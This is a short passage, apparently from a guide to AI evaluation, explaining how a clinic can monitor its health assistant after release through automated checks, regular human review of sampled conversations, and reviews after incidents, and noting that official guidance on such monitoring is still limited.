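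After the full release, the clinic can run its date check and dosage grader on every live reply, but people still need to read some conversations. *AI Evals* suggests reading 10 to 20 a week, especially unusual ones, and at least 100 new ones in each full review, typically every two to four weeks. It also recommends a full review after any incident or sudden rise in complaints. The clinic should include some randomly chosen conversations each time, because its existing checks will mostly find faults the clinic already knows about.

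Official advice on monitoring AI systems after release is still limited. NIST (2026) reviewed the literature and held three workshops on the subject, and reports repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. Monitoring is also slow for a small organisation. At 100 messages a day, the clinic would need about 11 months to collect 33,000 live replies, the number of outputs in its test, and it would probably have changed the assistant several times by then.
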